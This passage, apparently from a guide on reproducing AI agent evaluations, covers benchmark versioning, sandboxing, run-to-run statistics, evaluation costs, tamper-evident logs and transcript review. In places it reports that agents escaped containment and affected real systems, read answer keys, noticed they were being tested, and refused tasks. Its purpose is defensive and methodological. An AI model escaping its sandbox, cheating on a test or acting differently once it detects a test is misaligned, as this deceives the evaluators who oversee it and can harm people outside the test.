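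Version 4.0 followed in August. According to Terminal-Bench, the maintainers used Anthropic's method of running the tasks with a lot of headroom and then choosing settings that didn't affect the final scores. They raised the processor and memory limits and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. The leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Most remaining errors occur because a model refuses the task or exceeds its output token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit both the time and output token limits, and used more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.

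Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, also ran this calibration. Anthropic's models are in the ranking, so it helps that the maintainers have published the underlying data.

The maintainers also removed eight tasks. Two were too easy to separate current models, two had public solutions, models refused two, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. The maintainers say they fixed 19 others, while Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* results page gives the number as 20. The page also has results for three models on both versions:

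| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1% | 44.5% |

Removing tasks can't explain all of Opus 5's rise. Even if it had failed all eight of the removed tasks, dropping them would have raised its score only to 47.9%. The rest must come from the new limits, the repaired tasks, chance or different effort settings. Fable 5 went from half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol to 7 points ahead. Comparing one model's score on version 3.0 with another's on version 4.0 could easily put them in the wrong order.

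To prevent such comparisons, the maintainers adopted a rule for numbering versions. They change the first number when old runs are no longer valid and agents must attempt the tasks again, for example after a change in memory or instructions. They change the second number when evaluators can rescore the old outputs instead, and the third when the old scores still stand. Under this rule, version 2.1 would have needed a new first number.

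The maintainers put pinning a moving dependency (fixing the version of some outside software) in the third group. But old scores remain comparable only if the pinned version behaves like the one that agents used in the earlier runs.

Version 4.0 was still the latest release in early December 2026. The maintainers have published lists of planned fixes for later ones.

### Pinned images and live internet access

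A container starts from an image, a saved copy of its files and installed software. Developers usually build the image from a short recipe. If the recipe includes "install pandas" without a version number, a team that builds the image a year later gets a newer version. To avoid this, evaluators can save the finished image and identify it by a checksum of its contents instead of a tag, which can be reassigned to a different image. Terminal-Bench 4.0 pins both the finished images and the base images they are built from.

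A pinned image fixes only what is in the container when the agent starts. An agent that installs a package during its run gets whatever version the package's owner offers that day, even if the image is a year old. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used pinned images, but its tasks also relied on the internet, and by May 2026 its team had found nine tasks whose outside dependencies had changed since the benchmark's release.

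Internet access makes a test more realistic, since programmers look things up and download libraries, and so do attackers. It also makes the test impossible to repeat exactly. Evaluators can choose something in between:

| Network access | What the agent can get | Can another team repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only what is in the image | Yes, with the same image |
| A fixed collection of packages | The versions that evaluators chose | Yes, with a copy of the collection |
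| Saved web pages | The pages that evaluators saved | Yes, but no agent can follow a link beyond them |
| Live internet | Whatever is online that day | No |

For most coding tasks, a fixed collection of packages is the best compromise, because agents can install software that stays the same between runs. It favours agents whose approach the evaluators anticipated, because an agent that needs a library outside the collection fails for a reason that wouldn't exist in ordinary work. Evaluators who want to measure how well agents research current events must give them access to the live internet and accept that others can repeat only the procedure.

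Live web access also lets agents find answers that someone has posted online. Evaluators who allow it should save everything the agent receives, so that reviewers can look for copied solutions. They should also test all the models in the same period. If they test one model in March and another in June, part of the difference in scores may come from changes to the web.

Evaluators can still keep the scoring fixed. Bauer describes an automatic check to confirm that Terminal-Bench's scoring scripts can't download anything during a run. After every change to a task, two more checks require that the reference solution gets full marks and that doing nothing gets zero. If evaluators also run the reference solution on the day of a test, they can catch a dependency that has broken since the last change. Bauer also ran reference solutions in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a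 single clean run would miss.

### Keeping agents inside the test

Evaluators can't know in advance what an agent's commands will do, because the system under test writes them. This is one reason to keep Inspect and its model calls outside the sandbox. The evaluation log and the passwords for the model provider can then stay out of reach of the agent's commands.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three plug-ins for Inspect, which suit different levels of risk.

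| Plug-in | What it provides | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Compose | One or more containers on one machine | Getting started with agent tests |
| Kubernetes | Containers that start and stop on demand across many machines | Larger and more complex environments |
| Proxmox | Virtual machines | High-risk tests |

Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let an agent escape its container. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which adds a barrier but also slows startup and uses more computing resources.

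AISI considers separately which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects its host machine, and what the agent can reach over the network. An evaluation can need strict limits on one and loose limits on another. A test in which the agent only edits text files may need little host protection, while a hacking test may need a virtual machine and a closed network. At AISI, the senior person responsible for each evaluation and its technical lead decide how much isolation it needs. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the toolkit.

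Changing the sandbox can change the score as well as the risk, as the mismatch between Anthropic's results and the public ranking showed. A team that moves a benchmark from Docker to Kubernetes should rerun some old tasks before comparing new scores with old ones.

Evaluators need to treat containment as a requirement of the test, just like a correct scorer. In summer 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* each disclosed that agents had affected real systems or people outside their tests.

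AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they run, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. By 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluation work.

Changes to the controls on an agent also affect comparisons. An agent with restricted internet access has fewer ways to solve a task, and a monitor may stop a run that would previously have continued. Scores from before and after the change therefore come from different tests, so evaluators need to rerun the older model under the new controls before claiming that a newer model is better or worse.

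A team that reproduces a dangerous test also needs to reproduce its containment. If a developer publishes the tasks and scoring script but doesn't say what isolation the tasks require, another team can follow the instructions correctly and still cause harm. Each task's specification should list the required isolation along with the memory and time limits.

### Reporting a fault in the environment

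On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a hacking test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as the institute's hardest to date, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

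AISI also disclosed an error in the network's configuration. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the error gave the models a better starting position than intended, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to block access.

Because of the fault, the result doesn't establish that the models could have taken over the network from the intended starting point, but it does show that they could do the rest of the work once they had the extra access. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also still valid, provided that all three models worked on the same faulty network. Readers can draw these distinctions because AISI explained what the error made possible, rather than only noting that "minor configuration issues" had occurred.

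AISI also disclosed several deliberate choices. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its summary that AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking. Zorz lists others: nobody was defending the network, though automated protection was running on its machines; AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well inside the simulation; and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. These choices limit how far the result applies to real companies, most of which also rely on cloud services that Zero Energy doesn't have.

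The time allowed also mattered. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, almost twice the limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. Its success rate is 100% if the stopped run is excluded and 92% if it counts as a failure. AISI excluded it, since it reported on "every completed run". Only new runs on a repaired network could show how much the extra starting access helped.

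## Repeating runs and deciding whether a result was reproduced

A team can run the same agent twice on the same tasks, with the same model version, settings, container image and resource limits, and still get two different scores. Most agents generate text partly at random, and rounding on a busy server can change the text even without that randomness. Evaluators need to know how much scores can differ between identical runs before they can decide whether a second team has reproduced a score.

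### 60,000 attempts at 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this for coding agents on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to check whether a fix works. The study ran three open-weight models with each of two scaffolds, both at the model's recommended temperature and at zero. Ten runs of each of these 12 set-ups produced 60,000 attempts, or trajectories.

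The table gives the average of the ten runs' scores and their standard deviation, a measure of spread. About two thirds of runs usually score within one standard deviation of the average.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
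| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. A developer who ran an agent once before a change and once after could therefore see a gain of 2 or 3 points from chance alone.

The spread in scores was no smaller at temperature zero than at the recommended temperature in any of the six set-ups. The paper's summary mentions standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature zero, which is true of three of the six. Ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter, so the table doesn't prove that temperature zero makes scores noisier. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding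 Error Bars to Evals*, had advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it changes the behaviour under study.

The runs diverge early. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of attempts first differed at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one case at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two attempts shared their first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

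Longer tasks have more points where runs can diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, found the most variation between runs in tasks that involve several applications. On one task, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score, 0.80, but the Qwen model's other runs scored far lower.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs per agent a comparison needs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the true difference between two agents, then

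$$\text{runs} \geq 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, which was typical in their experiment, two runs of each agent are enough for a difference of 5 points. A difference of 2 points takes nine runs, and a difference of 1 point takes 36.

### Variation between tasks and within a task

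Those run counts apply to differences on the same 500 tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects to studies that measure only the spread between runs, because scores also vary by chance with the choice of tasks. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both give the same answers every time. Repeating the test will always put the second model ahead. But on a different set of 100 questions, either score could easily change by five, so the lead is weak evidence that the second model knows more.

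Miller's analysis separates the two sources. Let $p_i$ be the chance that an agent solves task $i$ in one attempt. The variation between tasks, $B$, is the variance of $p_i$ across tasks, and it is large when some tasks are easy for the agent and others are hopeless. The variation within a task, $W$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and it is large when the agent sometimes solves a task and sometimes fails it. With $n$ tasks and $K$ attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is

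$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}$$

More attempts shrink only the part that comes from $W$. More tasks shrink both.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives realistic values for $n$ and $K$. The company, which tests models independently of their developers, gives each agent three attempts at each of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. Suppose an agent scores 60%, with $B = 0.16$ and $W = 0.08$. These two values are invented, but the same $W$ on SWE-bench Verified would give a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs, well within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found. Then

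$$SE_{\text{new tasks}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 0.08/3}{66}} \approx 0.053 \qquad SE_{\text{same tasks}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.08/3}{66}} \approx 0.020$$

The first figure, 5.3 points, measures the uncertainty in how well the agent would do on other terminal tasks like these, and gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. The second figure, 2.0 points, measures the uncertainty in the score the agent would get if it attempted these 66 tasks again. That calculation omits $B$ because the tasks, and so their difficulty, stay the same.

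A second team that reruns the evaluation needs the standard error of 2.0 points. Both teams' scores have this standard error, so the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2} \times 2.0$, or 2.8 points, and 95% of differences due to chance will be smaller than $1.96 \times 2.8 \approx 5.6$ points. If the first team reports 60% and the second gets 55%, the gap doesn't indicate that anything went wrong.

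| Attempts per task | Standard error, new tasks | Standard error, same tasks | 95% limit for the gap between two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the company's general index and 56% in its coding index, which used the Codex scaffold. If both scores come from three attempts per task and $W$ is near 0.08, the 3-point gap is too small to show that the scaffold mattered.

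Treating the 198 attempts as 198 separate tasks is a common mistake. It gives a standard error of 3.5 points, which understates the uncertainty for new tasks and overstates it for a rerun of the same tasks.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". They ask evaluators to state which they are reporting. Two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, also shows that tests with equal scores can have different mixtures of $B$ and $W$. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent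 on each table problem, but the table problems differed more from one another. Repeated attempts would therefore steady the score more on the logic test than on the table problems.

Evaluators can estimate $W$ with as few as two attempts per task, because it equals the extra share of tasks that a second attempt solves. With three attempts, $W$ is a third of the share of tasks with mixed results, meaning one or two successes. In the example, about 16 of the 66 tasks would have mixed results.

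This method is safer than taking the standard deviation of a few total scores, which Wang warns can be quite inaccurate. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced a well-known coding scaffold, reported six runs on a 300-task version of SWE-bench. The scores averaged 17.9% with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, and the paper concluded that the average varied little. But allowing a second attempt at each task raised the share solved from 17.9% to 23.9%, so $W$ was about 0.06, which implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Scores from six more runs would probably be more spread out.

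### Related tasks and paired comparisons

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but they often come in clusters. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions made up of 250 problems in ten languages each, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points treating the questions as independent and 1.62 points allowing for the clusters. The 2,500 questions therefore provided about as much information as 700 independent ones. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error.

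If all clusters have $m$ tasks and the scores within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Agent benchmarks have clusters too. Three of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks involve FreeCAD, a design program, and an agent that can't operate it may fail all three. Evaluators should declare such groups before the run and treat each group as a single unit in their calculations. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

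Comparisons between models have an advantage that single scores lack. If two models attempt the same tasks, evaluators can subtract one score from the other task by task and compute the standard error of those differences. Tasks that are hard for both models then cancel out. With standard errors $SE_1$ and $SE_2$ and a correlation $r$ between the two models' task scores,

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\,r\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

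Wang measured paired differences for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation near 0.5 between the two models' results. With one attempt at each of 66 tasks and scores around 60%, one model would have to lead by about 12 points, or 17 without pairing, before evaluators could expect the lead to hold on other tasks of the same kind. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant gap at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 when evaluators also average many attempts per problem.

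A rerun is the extreme case of a paired comparison because the model and the tasks are both the same, so everything in $B$ cancels and only $W$ remains. If both teams run the full set, their totals are enough to compare the runs. The second team needs the first team's score on every task if it runs only some of the tasks or wants to see which tasks account for a gap.

With more than two models, each extra comparison is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) ranked six open models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Six models allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and Mandujano Reyes concludes that claims about the models' order require pairing their results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. Evaluators can find ready-made versions of such methods in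 Python libraries such as *evalci* (2026), which is built for language model evaluations.

### A question-by-question rerun of HELM

Statistics can show that a gap is larger than chance would explain, but finding the cause requires looking at individual answers. Batzner and colleagues had both kinds of evidence when they reran Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B on 14 HELM benchmarks. They matched each local result to the official one using a fingerprint of the prompt and the correct answer, then counted how often the two scores were equal. They were able to match results for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

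All three failures were on the product-listings benchmark, where a newer version of pandas had led HELM to select different questions. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by rebuilding the old software. HELM selected the official run's questions with pandas 2.0.3 and the local run's questions with pandas 2.3.3. Because the two runs used different questions, even closely matching scores would not have shown that the result was reproduced.

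The largest disagreement among the matched results came from a faulty official score for Pythia on a test of simple logical reasoning. The official answers were empty and scored zero, while the local answers contained text and earned some points. HELM was set to cut off each answer on this test at the first line break, and every answer in the official run began with one, so the whole answer was removed. The official run appears to have accessed the model through the hosting company Together AI, whereas the local run used Hugging Face's software.

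The third cause was ordinary sampling. WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, uses a temperature of 1.0, and the official and local scores agreed on about 92% of items for all three models. If an item has a chance $p_i$ of scoring a point in each run, two runs agree when both succeed or both fail, so the expected agreement is the average of

$$p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2 = 1 - 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

which is $1 - 2W$. An agreement of 92% therefore needs a $W$ of only 0.04. The match isn't perfect, because the official files hold one answer per question although the settings asked for five, while the local files hold all five. Still, the level of agreement is about what a sound rerun of a random procedure would produce.

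Smaller differences remained, mostly in Pythia's answers. They could have come from numerical precision, the version of the weights or the way the software splits text into tokens, but the saved records weren't detailed enough to identify the cause. The method also compares scores rather than text, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

### What counts as a successful reproduction

Teams can use criteria of different strictness. The right one depends on the claim and on how random the procedure is.

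| Criterion | Where it makes sense | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | An open-weight model with the same software and chips, set up for repeatable output | Fails over harmless differences in wording |
| Identical score on every task | Tests that read token probabilities or otherwise leave little to chance | Fails if a few near-ties go the other way |
| Expected share of equal task scores, about $1 - 2W$ for single attempts | Sampled answers and agents | Needs an estimate of $W$ |
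| Average score within a margin | Claims about how well a model does | Passes if errors in opposite directions cancel |
| Same ranking, or same side of a threshold | Choosing a model or applying a policy | Passes if a fault shifts every model's score |

For agents, the first two are not achievable. With the $W$ of 0.08 from the Terminal-Bench example, two single runs would give different results on 16% of tasks even if the second team made no mistakes.

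The margin in the fourth row should come from the formula because a fixed limit, such as 5 points, suits few benchmarks. With $W$ at 0.08 and one attempt per task, chance alone can produce gaps of up to 9.7 points on 66 tasks but only 1.1 points on 5,000 questions.

A gap inside the chance limit is weak evidence that the second team reproduced the result. The limit widens as the test gets noisier, so a careless team with few attempts would appear to reproduce almost any result. An equivalence test is stronger. The teams agree in advance on the largest difference that would not matter, and the second team succeeds only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its bounds in advance in this way. It also includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, to check that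 the method doesn't report a difference where none exists.

Showing that two scores are equivalent takes many more attempts than most teams make. Suppose the margin is 5 points and both teams run the 66 tasks three times. The 90% interval extends 4.7 points on either side of the observed difference, so the scores would have to be within 0.3 points of each other to count as equivalent. Even identical set-ups would pass this test only 9% of the time. With ten attempts per task, they would pass 88% of the time. A fair report therefore allows three verdicts: the scores agree within the margin, they differ by more than chance explains, or there were too few runs to tell.

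A second team should be expected to reproduce only the parts of a ranking that the original data could establish. For example, if two agents' true scores on the 66 tasks differ by 2 points, a run with three attempts per task will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

Running more attempts also does not correct for differences in procedure. Artificial Analysis repeats an attempt up to ten times if a provider's safety filter blocks it, and gives zero only if every repeat fails. A team that gave zero at the first block would get lower scores however many times it ran the test. When a gap exceeds the chance limit, rules for handling blocked attempts and similar cases are among the first things to compare.

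### What repeated runs cost

For short questions, repetition is cheap. Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of running a model on 1,000 questions with brief answers, and even with an expensive model and a second model as judge, they arrived at $1.60. Agents are another matter. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort cost $7.09 for a single coding task in September, and Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $12. If Terminal-Bench tasks cost the average amount, the bill for Astra would be:

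| Attempts at each of 66 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | $470 |
| 3 | $1,400 |
| 10 | $4,700 |
| 30 | $14,000 |

Many research groups could pay for three attempts with one model, but few could pay for ten attempts with each of ten leading models, which would cost $47,000 at Astra's price. Cheaper models would lower that total. Artificial Analysis lists average costs per task in its general index from $0.18 for GPT-5.6 Luna to $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. Groups with their own chips can also repeat runs of smaller open-weight models. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours for 80 of their 120 runs, or roughly 44 GPU hours per run of the 500 tasks.

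Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects older cost figures for whole projects. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, and running everything eight times would have cost $320,000. One evaluation on PaperBench, where agents have to replicate machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, so a study of six models with three runs each would exceed $150,000. The article warns that money now limits academics, journalists and even government institutes before technical skill does. If only the large developers can afford reliable evaluations, outsiders will have to trust their results.

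Whether eight runs are worth the price depends on whether the result is meant to cover the same tasks or new ones. In the Terminal-Bench example, going from one attempt per task to eight costs eight times as much. It cuts the standard error from 3.5 points to 1.2 for the same tasks, but only from 6.0 to 5.1 for new tasks. Someone who wants to know how good an agent is at terminal work in general would gain more by spending the money on more tasks, if they exist. With a budget of 198 attempts, 198 tasks tried once would give a standard error for new tasks of 3.5 points, 66 tasks tried three times give 5.3, and 22 tasks tried nine times would give 8.8.

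Testing fewer tasks is easiest to defend when the claim is only about how models rank. Question sets often contain many items that don't help distinguish models, and Hugging Face cites work that cut the computing needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best method it found achieves a reduction by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by keeping only the tasks that past agents solved 30 to 70% of the time. The resulting score can't replace the full benchmark score because the easiest and hardest tasks are missing. The smaller set is also poorly suited to finding rare failures, which may occur only in the dropped tasks.

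To estimate the score itself, the team should draw the smaller set of tasks at random before seeing any results, keeping related tasks together. How much this saves depends on what the first team published. Suppose a second team can afford only 33 of the 66 tasks, with three attempts at each. If it has only the first team's total score, the two scores can differ by almost 12 points through chance alone. If it has the first team's score on every task, it can compare results on the same 33 tasks, which reduces the difference that chance can produce to about 8 points.

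## Keeping records that others can inspect and rescore

Scores for each task show a second team where its results differ from the first team's, but to find out why, it also needs to see what each agent did. An evaluation log can hold both, but evaluators have to decide what to record before the run because they can't recover a missing tool output once the sandbox is gone.

### What to save

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into three parts: what the agent received, what it did, and what it submitted and how that was scored. The first part is harder to record than it sounds because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider can each add instructions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting instructions on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks.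 If agents couldn't find the information, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and set a flag to "false". Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the scorer treated the explanation as an answer. A log with only the benchmark's prompt would not show that the scaffold's instructions had caused the problem.

| What to save | What readers can check with it |
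|---|---|
| Versions of the tasks, harness and scaffold, and the checksum of the container image | Whether two runs used the same test |
| Settings at the start, and every change during the run | Whether all tasks ran under the same conditions |
| Every message, tool call and tool output, with times | What the agent saw and did |
| The final answer, exactly as the agent gave it | Whether another scorer would accept it |
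| The scorer's input, rubric, decision and reasons | Whether the mark was right |
| Errors, retries and the limit that ended an attempt | Whether a zero reflects the model or the equipment |
| Human interventions, with name, time and reason | Whether somebody helped, stopped or excluded an attempt |

In a log, tool outputs matter as much as the agent's own messages. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AgentHarm, a test of how harmful agents can be. Its error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that it was a test, and researchers noticed this only later. Errors also need their own entries. Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent can hit a provider's request limit and give up without reporting the error, and the harness then records a wrong answer.

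Inspect saves most of these things, but by default it logs the raw request and reply only for the first few calls to each model and for any call that fails, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. A separate option saves every request and reply. When an evaluator resumes an interrupted run, Inspect writes a new log and carries over the finished attempts, so deleting the old log may delete the only record of what went wrong.

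UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* explains that Inspect also records who changed a setting during a run, when and why. After a crash, an evaluator can close the unfinished attempts as errors, and the repaired log can still have the status "success". Readers should count the attempts that ended in errors rather than rely on the status.

### Applying a corrected scorer to old answers

A team that saves a model's answers along with its scores can correct a scoring mistake without rerunning the model, as Epoch AI did with a faulty FrontierMath problem. Such mistakes can be large. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in METR's HCAST benchmark that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, the scorer accepted too narrow a range of numbers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

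What counts as an answer depends on the task. For a multiple-choice question, it is a letter, and for a customer-service agent, it is the final state of the database. A scorer that runs tests on files can't use a coding agent's closing message, so the log has to include the changed files or a copy of the container.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) completely separates running an agent from scoring it. The software first runs the agent and records everything, and ten scoring modules then read only the saved record. Someone who writes a new module can apply it to old runs if the record contains what the module needs.

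OpenEval, an open repository of evaluation results, applies the same separation to individual questions, or items. Each entry holds one item, the models' responses to it, and a list of scores for each response. Each score includes its metric and, where relevant, the reference answer, judging model and rubric, so a single response can have scores from different scorers. The repository covers 64 benchmarks, with more than 225,000 items and 8 million responses.

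Item-level data also lets people repair a benchmark after agents have run it. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service test on which Liu found unscored conversations, and judged 25 of its 50 tasks to be flawed. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts, averaged across 13 agents, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The recalculation required no new runs, but it did require each agent's results on individual tasks, not just its overall percentage.

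The two averages imply that agents passed the excluded tasks only $2 \times 20.8 - 40.0 = 1.6\%$ of the time. Part of the rise was predictable, since the researchers had started their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. The reason for excluding a task is the fault they found in it, and they list one for each of the 25.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

Some changes to a log are legitimate. When someone corrects a score in Inspect, the log keeps the original value beside the new one and records who made the change, when and why. Evaluators can also mark an attempt as invalid without deleting it. These features document honest corrections, but the history is stored in the same file as the scores, so anyone who can rewrite that file can alter both.

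A hash makes such changes detectable. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and anyone with the same file gets the same fingerprint. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the fingerprint of a file containing only the character 0 begins with 5feceb66. If someone changes the 0 to a 1, the fingerprint begins with 6b86b273.

For a series of transcripts, evaluators can link the fingerprints in a chain. If $t_i$ is the $i$-th transcript and $H$ is the hash method, then

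$$c_i = H(c_{i-1},\, t_i)$$

so each value depends on every transcript up to that point. A toy version is simple enough to work by hand. Replace each transcript with a single command, add up the positions of its letters in the alphabet (a = 1, b = 2 and so on), add 31 times the previous chain value, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from zero.

Suppose the agent ran `cat answers`, which prints a file called "answers", in the second of three transcripts. This suggests that it read the answer key. Someone later changes the command in the transcript to `cat results`.

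| Transcript | Original command | Letter sum | Chain value | Command after the change | Letter sum | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run tests | 136 | 136 | run tests | 136 | 136 |
| 2 | cat answers | 123 | 339 | cat results | 138 | 354 |
| 3 | run code | 80 | 589 | run code | 80 | 054 |

The evaluators published the last value, 589, on the day the run ended. An auditor who receives the altered transcripts computes 054 and knows that something has changed. If the evaluators also published the values in between, the auditor can see that the first mismatch is at transcript 2.

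The toy method is easy to cheat because any rearrangement of the same letters has the same sum, but nobody has publicly shown how to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 fingerprint.

The chain proves only that the record has not changed since the evaluators published the value. They could have written a false transcript, or thrown away an embarrassing run before publishing. They could also quietly replace 589 with 054 if the only copy of the value is on their own website. Evaluators should therefore send the value to someone else as soon as the run ends, and state in the registered plan how many runs to expect.

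A digital signature also shows who vouches for the value. The evaluators sign with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. They can still sign a different version later, which is another reason for an outsider to hold the first one.

Code can have the same protection. Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, labels each commit with a hash of its contents and history, so a log that includes the full hash identifies the exact code.

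Evaluators who correct a score should leave the original file unchanged, save the corrected log as a new file, and add the new file's fingerprint to the end of the chain with a note of what changed. Even a harmless conversion to a smaller file format changes the fingerprint, so they should either convert logs before publishing the fingerprint or keep both versions.

### From transcripts to counts

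Reading every transcript by hand is often impossible. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) turned to AI reviewers because it had tested too many models on too many benchmarks, as it explains in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Staff from CAISI, the UK's AISI, METR and other organisations then set out a common method in Dubois and colleagues' paper. The paper uses Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with the software developer Meridian Labs. The logs it can read include those from Inspect, Claude Code and several commercial recording tools, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

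The method has seven steps. The paper's example concerns Cybench, a hacking benchmark on which a model had scored unexpectedly low.

| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| State the purpose | Find out whether anything made the results invalid |
| Prepare the logs | Remove empty and incomplete runs, and put the data in one format |
| Explore | Read low-scoring attempts, and search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" |
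| Refine the question | Ask whether refusals caused the failures |
| Build a scanner | Have a model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to total refusal |
| Validate the scanner | Compare its labels with a researcher's |
| Use the results | Count refusals by model, or run the affected attempts again |

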